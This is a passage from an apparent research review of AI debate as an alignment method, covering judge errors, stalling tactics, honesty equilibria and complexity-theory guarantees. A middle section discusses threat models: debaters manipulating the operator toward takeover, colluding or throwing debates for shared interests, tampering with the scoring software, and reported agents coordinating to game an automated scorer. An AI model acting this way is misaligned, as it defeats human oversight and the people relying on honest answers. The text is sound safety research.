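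The result is worse when the judge expects ones to be rare, because a judge who stays at 50% at least knows that nothing has been settled. Suppose the judge gives each of ten facts a 1% chance of being a one, but all ten are ones. The probability the judge assigns to an odd number of ones starts at 9%, jumps to 92% when the first fact is revealed, falls to 7% with the second and rises to 93% with the third. The judge is confident at every point, and the last person to speak decides the outcome. If the judge's probabilities are right, such a world is extraordinarily unlikely, but Kovařík and Carey warn that a judge who starts with the wrong probabilities might face such swings regularly.

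They suggest testing for this kind of failure by reversing the order of speaking. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, since its worst-case error is at least half the gap between the two possible final estimates. By this test, Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates would be suspect, because judges did much better when the honest side spoke first. Passing the test is much less informative, since in the example with eight ones the order makes no difference and the answer is still wrong by 0.3.

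### Unfair questions and stalling

Some questions take more work to argue on one side than on the other. Suppose the question is whether five parts of a machine all work, and they do. The judge initially gives each part an even chance of working, and each debater can reveal two facts. Alice answers yes and shows that two parts work, while Bob answers no and talks about something irrelevant. Three parts remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that all five work at 1/8, and Bob wins by a wide margin with the false answer.

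Bob can also use up Alice's turns. Kovařík and Carey add to a question an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. For example, a company's accounts may have gone missing, which would make them worthless unless an auditor kept copies. Both possibilities are so unlikely that they don't affect the judge's initial estimate. When Bob reveals that the accounts did go missing, the estimate drops to 0, and Alice has to use a turn revealing the copies to restore it.

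If the question has many such problems, Bob can raise one after another until the debate ends. He does even better if a problem takes one statement to raise and several to resolve. If each debater has twelve turns and each problem takes four statements to resolve, Alice can resolve only three. Bob can raise a fourth, leaving the judge certain of the wrong answer, and still have eight turns to spare. OpenAI's debaters met the same difficulty in their free-text debates. Weaker debaters may also complicate matters in the hope of a lucky result. Kovařík and Carey note that losing Go players sometimes do this, and they expect the same in debates.

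### When a short debate is enough

For two kinds of question, a debate can bring the judge close to the truth long before every fact has been revealed. In one kind, each fact counts as separate evidence, like independent replies to a questionnaire, so it moves the judge's log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by an amount that doesn't depend on the other facts. Each debater presents the strongest evidence for its own side, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The final error depends on how much more unused evidence one side has than the other.

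If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, anyone can calculate a limit on this error. Suppose 20 facts bear on the question and each debater has revealed five. If the last fact on each side moved the log-odds by 0.1, each of the ten remaining facts can move them by at most 0.1, and all ten together by at most 1. A judge who is now at 50% would end up between 27% and 73% after seeing everything. The debate can also stop early once the debater who is behind has too few turns left to catch up.

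In the other kind of question, the importance of the facts decreases at a known rate. Kovařík and Carey assume that each fact on the list can matter at most half as much as the one before it, and that each argument reveals only one more binary digit of a fact's value. If *L* measures how much the answer can vary between worlds, the error after each debater has made *N* arguments is at most *L* / 2<sup>⌊√*N*⌋</sup>, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is a sixteenth of *L* after 16 arguments each, and about a thousandth after 100.

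These guarantees are useful only to someone who knows beforehand that a question is of the right kind. Choosing a car by its pros and cons may come close to the first kind. For most of the hard questions debate is meant for, nobody knows how much the next argument could matter. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates fit their assumptions.

### A judge who allows for selection

The judge in feature debate makes one mistake, treating the revealed facts as if they had been chosen at random. In the example with eight ones, a judge who avoided this mistake would know that Bob reveals zeros whenever he can. But that doesn't help as long as each debater reveals only two facts, because any number of ones from two to eight would lead Alice to reveal two ones and Bob two zeros. The average over those cases is still five.

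When each debater can reveal three facts, the wiser judge does much better. Bob has no third zero to reveal, so the judge concludes that there are exactly two zeros and arrives at 0.8.

| Facts each debater reveals | Estimate if the judge ignores selection | Estimate if the judge allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Heckett and Conitzer later developed a formal theory of such judges in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025). They assume that the side that is right usually has more and better arguments available, and they study how to choose the rule that decides the winner. In one of their scenarios, a politician listens to two economists and sets up a game that shows roughly how many examples each could have given.

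The wiser judge in the table benefits because Bob can't invent a third zero. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that competing debaters who can say anything without penalty can prevent even a judge who interprets their statements in the best possible way from doing better than with no debate. Such a judge never has to do worse, because the judge can ignore the debaters. Economists call this situation cheap talk, after a model by Crawford and Sobel. Allowing for selection therefore helps only when the judge can check at least some of what the debaters say.

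### Debaters who can make claims

Feature debate also leaves out most of what people do when they argue. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob could make claims about things the judge hadn't seen, such as the number of primes in a range, and challenge each other's claims. If the debaters can do that here, the difficult examples become easy. Bob, who says that five of the ten facts are ones, has to say how many are in each half of the list, as Alice did with her primes. After at most four steps, they disagree about a single fact, and the judge settles it with the one permitted check. The same method works for odd and even, because a debater who is wrong about the whole list must be wrong about one of its halves.

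Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this, writing that high-level claims, which an opponent can later hold a debater to, "seem critical for the success of debate". They leave a model with such claims to future work. Their examples therefore show what can go wrong when debaters compete mainly by choosing which evidence to show, but don't refute the 2018 proposal. The later experiments that hid a story from the judge roughly fit that description.

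However, halving the list means the judge sees only one of the ten facts and has to take the rest of Alice's count on trust. The only reason to trust it is that Bob would have challenged it if it were wrong.

### What an unchallenged claim is worth

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (July 2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski asked what instructions would make a judge reward debaters for arguing in this way. He imagined a list of numbers too long for the judge to add up. One debater says the sum is 92. The other says it is 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second.

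The obvious instruction to the judge, to favour the answer that seems more likely to be true, causes problems both early and late in training. Early on, both debaters make many mistakes, so the judge has no reason to believe the 50 or the 41, and the second debater gains nothing by giving these figures. Late in training, the debater who answers first can pick the right answer, which forces the other to defend a wrong one if the answers have to differ. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater whatever the second one says. Even catching the first debater in an error has little effect, since the error may not matter and doesn't make the second answer right.

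Demski considered two stricter rules and rejected both. Under the first, every claim stands until someone refutes it, so the debater with the last word wins. Under the second, the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, so it is safest to say as little as possible. In his imaginary debate, the debater who says 92 refuses to give figures for the two halves and wins because it has a reputation for usually being right.

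Christiano replied the next day with a rule for the judge that depends on the time remaining. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. If there is time for *N* more steps and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes the debater could have defended it in a debate of *N* steps. Under this rule, a debater who supports an answer beats one who refuses to, because the judge counts the support in the answer's favour unless the opponent attacks it.

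The rule is circular. The judge is right to trust unchallenged claims only if the opponent is good at finding false ones and has a reason to point them out. The opponent gets good at this only if the judge already rewards it, which means treating the debaters as reliable before they are. Christiano agreed that the assumption is false at the beginning of training. He called the question of what a judge can infer from two answers that both survive a debate of a given length "basically the open research question", but he didn't think it was delaying the work. OpenAI told its judges to assume both debaters' answers were reasonable, and in his experience the debater with simple, conclusive arguments usually won.

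Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed breaking the circle by letting judges state their honest opinion and asking only yes-or-no questions, with one debater assigned to each side. The judge would then have no initial reason to trust one side more. The debaters could learn the basics from records of human debates instead of relying on early verdicts. Demski said this greatly reduced his concern, though he had heard the objection that many yes-or-no questions have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong". Most later experiments with assigned answers follow Kosoy's approach in this respect, so they provide little evidence about the problem Demski raised.

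The assumption is still in use. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models several systems that answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, there is no debate and the human has to accept their answer. Accepting it is safe only if at least one of the systems would object to a false answer.

### One honest debater

Later in 2020, Demski returned to this assumption in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He observed that the PSPACE argument requires the judge to assume at least one debater is honest, since the judge must accept claims about huge computations until someone disputes them. He didn't want a judge to have to treat claims as honest at a stage of training when most are dishonest.

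A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's debate rules defended the assumption. They argued that if only a few claims are dishonest, opponents will expose them, training will discourage them, and the judge can soon trust unchallenged claims. If many claims are dishonest, nearly every long argument will contain at least one, and debate will almost never produce a good answer anyway. The commenter added that assuming one debater is honest is different from believing whatever anyone says, because a judge who sees two conflicting answers doesn't know which to trust, but can accept an answer that the opponent doesn't challenge.

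Demski replied that a statement can be honest in a weaker sense, that no single honest reply would change the judge's mind, or in a stronger sense, that it would survive a whole debate. A proposed route for a travelling salesman needs only the weaker kind of honesty, because one reply can point out a stretch that is longer than claimed. The weaker kind seemed to him much easier to establish, since each reply has to be reliable only about the statement before it. A count over an enormous range needs the stronger kind, and debaters who haven't learned it yet can keep deferring the contradiction past the end of the debate. He suggested training for the weaker kind first, then letting the judge use the resulting system as an assistant while training the next one.

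### Whether honesty is an equilibrium

In the post, Demski mainly aimed to defend debate on a weaker assumption than factored cognition. He assumed that every bad argument has what he called a defeater, an explanation of its flaws that a person would accept. However, good arguments may also have replies that are convincing but dishonest. He argued that in a zero-sum game, a debater with nothing honest left to say would rather make such a reply than concede, because the two sides would then go back and forth until time ran out, and an even chance of having the last word is better than certain defeat. He therefore proposed a scoring rule that wasn't zero-sum.

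The alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in a long exchange in the comments. He wrote that a dishonest debater may well keep going but won't necessarily win, since Demski's own assumption is that an honest debater can always answer a dishonest argument. If the dishonest side always runs out of replies before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium. If the replies never run out, honesty and dishonesty are both equilibria.

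Shah also proved that the honest debater always wins a debate of unlimited length if a finite tree of small, checkable steps supports the true answer. It therefore can't do better by lying. The honest debater first states the steps at the top of the tree. The opponent has to dispute one of them, and the honest debater supports that one with smaller steps. This continues until the judge can check the disputed step.

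Demski found a gap in the proof, which he illustrated with the sum 2 + 2. The honest debater says 4 and breaks the sum into steps. The opponent disputes none of them and instead argues that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, which is 5. When the honest debater asks which of its own steps is wrong, the opponent replies that it can't say but that one of them must be. If the honest debater then examines the opponent's argument, the opponent can support each false step with another false step and never reach one that the judge can check. The proof therefore works only if the rules make each debater attack the other's argument. Shah answered that the debate could explore both arguments side by side, which would take twice the work.

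By the end, they agreed on most of this. Demski conceded that honesty is an equilibrium in the ordinary game, though an extremely weak one, because the losing debater does no worse by lying than by conceding. He also gave up most of the case for his own scoring rule. Shah's strongest point was about the worst case, in which every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing reply. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski thought it prudent to assume this worst case, since he had no strong reason to believe that people are hard to fool. He could only hope that dishonest replies are harder to find than honest ones, which is a claim about training, not equilibria. He wrote that the discussion had left him somewhat less confident in debate.

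The dispute is therefore about length again, as it was in Kovařík and Carey's stalling example. Another commenter described how a chain of replies, each of them convincing, could grow too long for any judge to hear. One side talks for 10 minutes, the other needs 20 to explain an exception that makes the first argument wrong, the first side needs 40 to explain an exception to that exception, and so on. Six turns take ten and a half hours.

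Later theoretical work uses a stricter standard than the one Demski and Shah discussed. Under the definition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a set of rules succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, so it isn't enough for honesty to be one equilibrium among several. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further, with rules that make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. If the original claim is correct, a debater who breaks every claim down honestly and correctly always wins. If it is wrong, the opponent can efficiently find a flawed subclaim to show the human judge. This holds for every question, not just on average. The opponent's job is to find a flaw in the other side's argument, so it can't switch to an argument of its own as in the 2 + 2 example. But finding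 the flawed subclaim helps only if the judge can then see the flaw, which the judge can't do in the worst case Shah described.

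## Debaters that gain by acting outside the debate

In the models of the previous section, a debater can only argue. A real debater is a program on a computer, and the person it talks to can do more than pick a winner. The rules list the moves the designers had in mind, but training rewards whatever leads to a win. A debater that could change the recorded score, or get someone to change it, could win without a good argument. Kovařík and Carey mention this possibility as an extension of their general framework, in which the judge's experiment might bypass the debate and set the rewards directly.

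Cohen's main worry in *The “AI Debate” Debate* (July 2020) was that a debater would trick the operator into running a program that takes over the world, replaces the operator and settles the debate in that debater's favour. He worried much less about judges who can't follow the arguments, because people would survive bad judging and could try other debate rules. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites his post for the concern that debaters could use deception to sway the judgement, which is closer to the problem he worried about less.

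### How far ahead a debater looks

Cohen first considered a superintelligent chatbot with no opponent. The chatbot prints one word at a time, and after each word the operator types something or just presses enter. It tries to maximise some function of the operator's next *N* inputs, and Cohen called *N* its horizon.

With a horizon of 1, the chatbot chooses each word only for its effect on the next input. Cohen was fairly sure that such a chatbot would never construct a dangerous argument. With a long horizon, the chatbot gains by taking control of the keyboard, because it can then determine all later inputs. He thought a chatbot with a horizon of a million would very likely take over the world, and that one with a horizon of a thousand might. These figures are intuitions, and the only reference point he offered was the length of rebuttals in peer review, which he admitted wasn't a great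 one.

A debater rewarded at the end of a debate has to look ahead at least that far. Cohen therefore suggested starting with very short debates and lengthening them until they just begin to be useful. This works only if debates become useful before they become dangerous, and he expected the lengths at which these happen to vary a lot between topics. A debate about how to stop other people from deploying dangerous AI might be especially risky. Short debates can be useful on some questions, as they were for Carro and colleagues' judges, but a hard scientific question may need a much longer one.

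One commenter thought that even a horizon of 1 could be dangerous, because the next input might be a long time coming. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operators are about to leave for a month. The chatbot then maximises

*W* = 0.999 *U* + 0.001 *V*,

where *U* is its reward if they stay and *V* its reward if they go. Even if maximising *U* is harmless, *V* favours plans that take a month, and there may be a message that serves *V* at almost no cost to *U*. Cohen replied that the chatbot could only print one word, so it had no way to carry out such a plan. The commenter agreed that a strict exchange of single words was probably safe, but called it totally useless, and Cohen agreed with that too.

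His own remedy, which avoids having to find a safe length, is to put the human judge in a sealed room and end the debate when the judge leaves. Whatever the judge does outside comes after the result is final, so a debater that cares only about the current debate gains nothing by influencing it. If training produces a system with longer-term aims, it may still have an incentive to influence what the judge does after leaving.

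### Whether an opponent helps

Adding a second debater did not reassure Cohen much. If both debaters would take control given the chance, he saw little reason to expect the operator to trust neither. He compared them to equally matched basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite ends of the three-point line. Their balls may collide above the hoop repeatedly, but he thought one would probably go in unless the shot was very hard.

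The comparison leaves out the reward for blocking an opponent's attempt to act outside the debate. A debater can win without making such an attempt itself, by telling the judge what the other debater is trying to do. The danger then depends on whether these attempts are easier to make or to expose. A commenter in a related discussion thought it plausible that the really dangerous outcomes are easier to avoid than to reach, since they don't happen by chance, but added that this might well be false.

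Cohen had argued that researchers didn't need to know in advance whether debate was useful, because if it isn't dangerous, people can try it and find out. Christiano disagreed. He thought debate was unlikely to be safe unless its honest answers were about as good as what a malicious system could produce, because people need those answers to keep the malicious system in check. With weaker answers, they would be back to supervising a much smarter system on their own.

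Christiano also doubted that Cohen's scenario would come first, because if an AI could easily kill its operator to win a debate, someone else's AI had probably already killed the operator for money. Cohen objected that, on this reasoning, malicious systems would reach any given level of ingenuity before safe ones. Cohen expected the leading one or two teams to be at least a few months ahead of everyone else, and perhaps more than a year, which would give them time to be careful. Christiano expected valuable systems to be widespread long before any system was that dangerous. Cohen lowered his confidence and proposed separate research plans for the two cases.

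### Debaters with a shared interest

On 3 July 2020, Kovařík published a post about debates that are not zero-sum. He assumed that Cohen's problem had been solved, so that the debaters don't try to escape and care only about the reward for their answers. He argued that even then, debate works only if it stays zero-sum, and that well-meant changes to the scoring, such as penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, can stop it from being zero-sum.

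In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's answer that is hard to explain. Pointing the flaw out improves its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but there is a 10% chance that the judge just gets confused. Suppose the debater would otherwise win half the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win, pointing out the flaw is worth

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545,

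which is better than 0.5. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, it is worth only

0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495,

and the debater does better to keep quiet about a fatal flaw. Kovařík suggested checking any change to the rules by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people. He also wanted to allow debate only on questions where there are strong reasons to think it safe, which might include checking mathematical proofs.

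Opposed interests matter because the judge has to trust claims that neither debater challenges. If both debaters benefit from a false claim, neither will challenge it.

Shared interests can also arise without any change to the scoring. Training may teach two systems slightly different proxies for winning, and they may then find an outcome that both count as a win. Even systems with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they believe different things. In Kovařík's example, he thinks something is chocolate and someone who hates him thinks it is poison, so both are happy for him to eat it. He expected self-play to prevent most such cases, because copies of one model have the same goals and beliefs. But copies would also share any goals unrelated to the debate. BlueDot's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives an example in which two models debate whether a laboratory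 should deploy them for internal use, and the one arguing against deployment loses on purpose.

The problem is worse if debaters remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argued that such memory gives debaters no reason to play differently, since in a repeated zero-sum game they can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. That argument doesn't apply if the debaters have something to gain together, because one can then lose a debate in return for a favour in a later one.

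### Two debaters or three

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* uses a model to show that a weak shared interest among debaters need not ruin a debate. In the model, there are two possible answers, and the true one is slightly easier to support. The debaters answer in turn, each knowing the earlier answers, and then present evidence. If the debate is long enough, the answer with more debaters behind it wins, and the true answer wins ties. The human then credits a randomly chosen debater on the winning side. Suppose the credit is worth 1 to a debater, and each debater loses 0.1 whenever the human gets the right answer.

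Suppose there are two debaters and the first lies. If the second also lies, it has an even chance of the credit, worth 0.5. If it tells the truth, it wins the tie and takes all the credit, worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The second debater therefore tells the truth, and the first foresees this and tells the truth too.

If the first two of three debaters give one true answer and one false one, the third decides which answer wins and shares the credit with the debater it sides with. It expects a payoff of 0.5 for choosing the false answer and 0.4 for choosing the true one, so it chooses the false one. The other two foresee this, so all three answer falsely. The general theorem is that when the shared interest is weak enough, an even number of debaters all answer truthfully and an odd number all answer falsely.

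This result supports the original two-debater proposal, but only while the interest stays weak. In the same model, if each debater loses more than half the value of the credit when the human is correct, both lie. Since they agree, no debate takes place and the human sees nothing wrong. The result also reverses if the false answer is easier to support. Both debaters then give it, even if they slightly prefer the human to be right.

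A debater with a hidden aim may not need the opponent's help. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The opponent has no reason to object, because the hint doesn't affect the verdict. Holland and colleagues' check for persistent errors gives the opponent a reason. In their formal model, a debater whose estimates are biased in one direction by more than a certain amount wins at most 1 debate in 150 under this check, while an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 3 in 5. Catching a bias half as large requires checking four times as many rounds.

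### The safeguards proposed in 2018

Irving and colleagues had already considered debaters that attack the judge or the software. They accepted that a sufficiently strong AI might talk a person into doing something dangerous, but thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough. Their first safeguard was to keep statements short, so that an attempt would take several statements and the opponent could win by pointing it out to the judge between them. When an answer is too long to show in full, the debaters reveal only small parts of it, so a debater can warn the judge about a harmful answer while most of it is still hidden.

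They also hoped to notice early successes at manipulation. For example, a debater learning to manipulate the judge might suddenly start winning every time it spoke first. They acknowledged that this doesn't help if the first successful attempt also frees the system from control.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that exposure by the opponent would also work against attacks on the software, though the incentive to report them is weaker. In its scenario, Alice changes the system so that the game is no longer zero-sum and both debaters win forever. Bob could win the current debate by reporting her, but if he also cares about later debates, he gains more by saying nothing. Cohen's question about how far ahead a debater looks therefore applies to the opponent as much as to the attacker.

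Irving and colleagues were uneasy about their own answer because debaters staying honest throughout training would be little evidence that debate could correct a sudden, large defection. Either would make people safer, but if they are safe only because no debater has ever tried to defect, the system probably can't cope with one that does. The opponent may never have had to expose a serious attempt, and letting it practise on real ones would be dangerous.

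*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument assumes low stakes, meaning that no single mistake can do unacceptable harm. A successful takeover would be such a mistake, so the argument does not cover Cohen's scenario.

### Planning to win

The objection came up again in the comments on a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. One commenter argued that a debater that wins by planning would very likely think of leaving the debate and interfering with the judge or the opponent. The commenter also argued that a debater that didn't plan this way would probably not be capable enough to make a decisive difference in the world. The commenter later called this a false dichotomy, because a system might plan to win while respecting the spirit of the rules.

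The commenter still thought destructive motives more likely than not. Debate training rewards winning but neither rewards nor penalises taking over the world. A system would therefore be indifferent to taking over unless it helped the system get something it wanted, and the commenter thought it probably would. Shah found a 50% chance of disaster plausible in this scenario and put his own estimate at perhaps 30%, though he called it very unstable.

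They differed more over what happens as systems become more capable. Another commenter described someone in a televised debate with a $1,000 prize. This person might blurt out a reply, think about what would persuade the judge, realise that advertising their business to the audience is worth more than the prize, or have plans so large that the prize doesn't matter. Shah agreed that these responses lie on a continuum, but thought systems might improve mainly by searching more efficiently among ordinary debating moves, without considering a wider range of actions. He claimed only that nobody could rule this out, and agreed that no plan justified confidence.

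Experiments on debate have hardly tested any of this, because the debaters could only write text. The closest case is in the Google DeepMind study, where the proposer learned to write fake comments from the judge only when it had no critic. Irving and colleagues would have hoped for this result, but a fake comment is easy to point out, and the critic had nothing to gain by ignoring it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and worked together to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. They were not debaters, and they would all have benefited from a way to fool the scorer, whereas debate is meant to give agents opposing interests.

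A direct test would give trained debaters a harmless way to alter the score, then record whether they use it and whether their opponents report it. The training experiments of 2026 did not include such a test.

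## Do results from complexity theory hold for systems that are trained?

Even debaters that only argue might not become honest. Much of the case that honesty wins rests on the 2018 PSPACE theorem, which assumes perfect players that training doesn't produce. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and didn't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy's usefulness depends on which of the theorem's assumptions training can approximately meet.

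### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. When Alice and Bob argued about the number of primes, the judge had little to do, but an honest Alice had to know the right count for every range Bob picked. The best method that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps to count the primes among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits. Going from 100 digits to 200 only doubles the number of rounds, but it raises the number of steps from about 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup>, so an honest Alice soon can't compute the counts she needs to play.

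The theorem also assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move. Its judge is an error-free algorithm that the designer can choose to suit the problem, whereas developers have to use whichever human judges are available. Finally, the theorem applies only to questions with a precise mathematical form, such as "How many primes are there below a million?", which excludes questions like "Is this contract fair?"

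For questions that are too hard, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Suppose the question is who wins a board game from a given position, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. Bob then plays to win quickly while she plays to delay, and if he hasn't won after 100 moves, she has justified her claim. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss a debater who answers confidently when it should admit ignorance, if its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

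### A simulation with random steps

One application of the theorem is checking a very long simulation. The debaters keep halving the disputed stretch, as they did with the primes, until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can compute. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this works only if the simulation involves no randomness.

Suppose each step is a coin toss and the simulation counts heads. Alice claims that 100 tosses gave 100 heads, with 50 heads after the first 50 tosses and 25 after the first 25. Whichever half Bob picks each time, they end up at a single toss that came up heads. Alice has chosen the noise so that each step is plausible on its own, even though the chance of 100 heads in a row is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

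Here Bob could simply point out that there are too many heads. In a simulation of an economy or an epidemic, there may be no such simple sign, and Irving and colleagues doubted that one always exists. They considered two other remedies:

- The question could specify all the random numbers in advance. This makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem applies again, but the debaters then have to work out what follows from those exact numbers. Trained systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially where tiny differences grow into large ones.
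- Bob could present a second run that is just as plausible as Alice's and supports a different decision. This would expose a misleading run, but a dishonest Bob could use the same move to discredit a typical one.

They left the problem open. They also noted that even simple statistics make debates longer. Checking the average of a million numbers by repeatedly halving the set takes 20 rounds, and the judge has to understand how the debaters describe each subset.

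### Ranking proposals by complexity class

Hubinger's July 2020 comparison of alignment proposals, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, also relies on perfect play. He assumes that the models are as strong as necessary, and that a person who can solve any problem in P but nothing harder can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a way of giving feedback under which any optimal model answers correctly.

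Several of his results concern HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised form of amplification in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who have the same kind of help. In weak HCH, the copies exchange ordinary text. In strong HCH, their messages can also contain pointers to texts of any length. Hubinger first proved that amplification with weak HCH accesses PSPACE, and soon afterwards raised this to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). His updated list was:

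| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
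| R | Solvable by a computer in any finite time | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In recursive reward modelling, people judge a system's work with help from other AI systems. The list includes only what Hubinger and others had proved by then, so a proposal might reach a larger complexity class than the one listed for it.

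The proof for weak HCH shows how such results work. Suppose a program runs for 10<sup>30</sup> steps and the person wants its final answer. They ask the model what state the program was in at the last step. They could work this out themselves from just the state one step earlier and the contents of a few memory cells, which they can also ask about. A step number has at most 31 digits, so every question is short. The starting state is known, and each later state follows from the one before, so a model that always agrees with the person's calculation must be right about the last step.

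The argument works only if every answer in the chain is right. If a trained model is wrong about step 1,000, the person will use that answer to work out step 1,001, and the error can spread to the end. Hubinger notes that without optimal play, debate reaches NP instead of PSPACE if one counts only the problems whose answers the person can verify.

A commenter on the first post objected that physical machines presumably can't solve problems outside P, but these proposals would solve such problems at equilibrium. So no machine anyone builds will be at equilibrium. Since the safety arguments are about equilibrium, they don't establish that the machine is safe. Another commenter agreed that the arguments don't carry over automatically, but didn't think this was bad news for the proposals. Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has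 those, but this commenter still trusted such algorithms more than ones with no proof. Hubinger thought it reasonable to read his own proofs as something like analogies.

The proofs seem useful as a check, since a proposal that failed even with perfect players would have a serious problem. But complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while a person has a fixed amount of time. One commenter noted that he could solve small examples of problems believed to lie outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. An AI system could far exceed its judge's abilities while solving only problems in P, and the 2018 theorem has little bearing on that case.

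### Limiting the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed that case in 2023. They consider a task that takes *T* steps, such as drafting a long contract, where a person could check any step but doesn't have time to check them all. Some steps depend on human judgement, which they treat as a black box that can only be queried.

Debate needs two debaters because the computation being judged relies on human judgment, which the theory treats as a black box. A theorem in complexity theory holds that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the method needs a precise mathematical definition of the computation, and the theorem is false in general for computations that consult a black box. With a second debater, the judge doesn't need that definition, because the opponent can point to the faulty step and the judge can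 ask a person about it.

A debate is doubly efficient if it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If questions to the black box have length *l*, the honest debater needs time *O*(*T* log *T*), the judge needs time *O*(*l* log *T*), and the number of questions to a person is *O*(1). *O* means "at most in proportion to", so the number of questions to a person has a fixed limit however long the task is.

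Another version handles random steps, including questions on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, Alice states the share of people who would see a clear flaw, say 75%. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed.

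The sum is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one debater chose at random, so Alice can no longer pick the noise. To get 100 heads in a row, she would have to claim that the coin nearly always lands heads. Bob would then stop the debate, and the judge would sample the disputed step to check her probability. In the caffeine review, sampling the step means asking people about the study.

The theorem for this version has one more condition. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every black-box answer by at most *δ* changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than *Kδ*. Let a *K*-Lipschitz computation with random steps decide a yes-or-no problem in time *T*, with questions of length *l*. Then there is a debate with cross-examination in which

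- the honest debater needs time *O*(*K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*),
- the judge needs time *O*(*K*<sup>2</sup> + *l* log *T*) and asks *O*(*K*<sup>2</sup>) questions,
- the judge says "yes" with probability at least 3/5 if the answer is yes, and at most 2/5 if it is no, whatever the dishonest side does.

Taking the majority verdict of about 100 such debates would raise the 60% to roughly 98%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised a version of this theorem, with slightly different rules and constants, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

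### What the 2023 theorem leaves open

The saving in human time depends on *K*. If the final answer copies one judgement picked at random from many, *K* is about 1. But if a plan works only when 100 judgements all come out "yes", and each does so 99% of the time, the plan works 37% of the time. Raising each judgement's chance of a "yes" by one percentage point raises the plan's chance of working by 63 points, so *K* must be at least 63. *K*<sup>2</sup> is then nearly 4,000, although the plan has only 100 judgements. The theorem saves human effort only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*, so it helps least with plans in which everything has to go right.

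The constants are large too. Under the published rules with *K* = 1, the judge samples the disputed step about 20 million times. The proof is about how the work required grows, so a practical version might need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list further gaps. Their results cover only tasks that a person could verify by reading the whole record, and a very capable system might do useful work that leaves no such record. The theorem counts the work of defending a solution but not any work the system does to find it. The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately. The model allows for noisy human judgement, but not for people who are reliably wrong about certain questions. If most people miss a flaw in a caffeine study, for example, Bob gains nothing by sending it to them.

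*How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) questions another assumption, that the two models are equally capable and one of them is truthful. It therefore develops methods that use a single prover and still work when the computation queries a black box.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reduced the judge's work even further in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which measures that work by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits are enough, or 33 for a circuit of about a billion gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge looks up that gate's output and its two inputs. However, the debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power.

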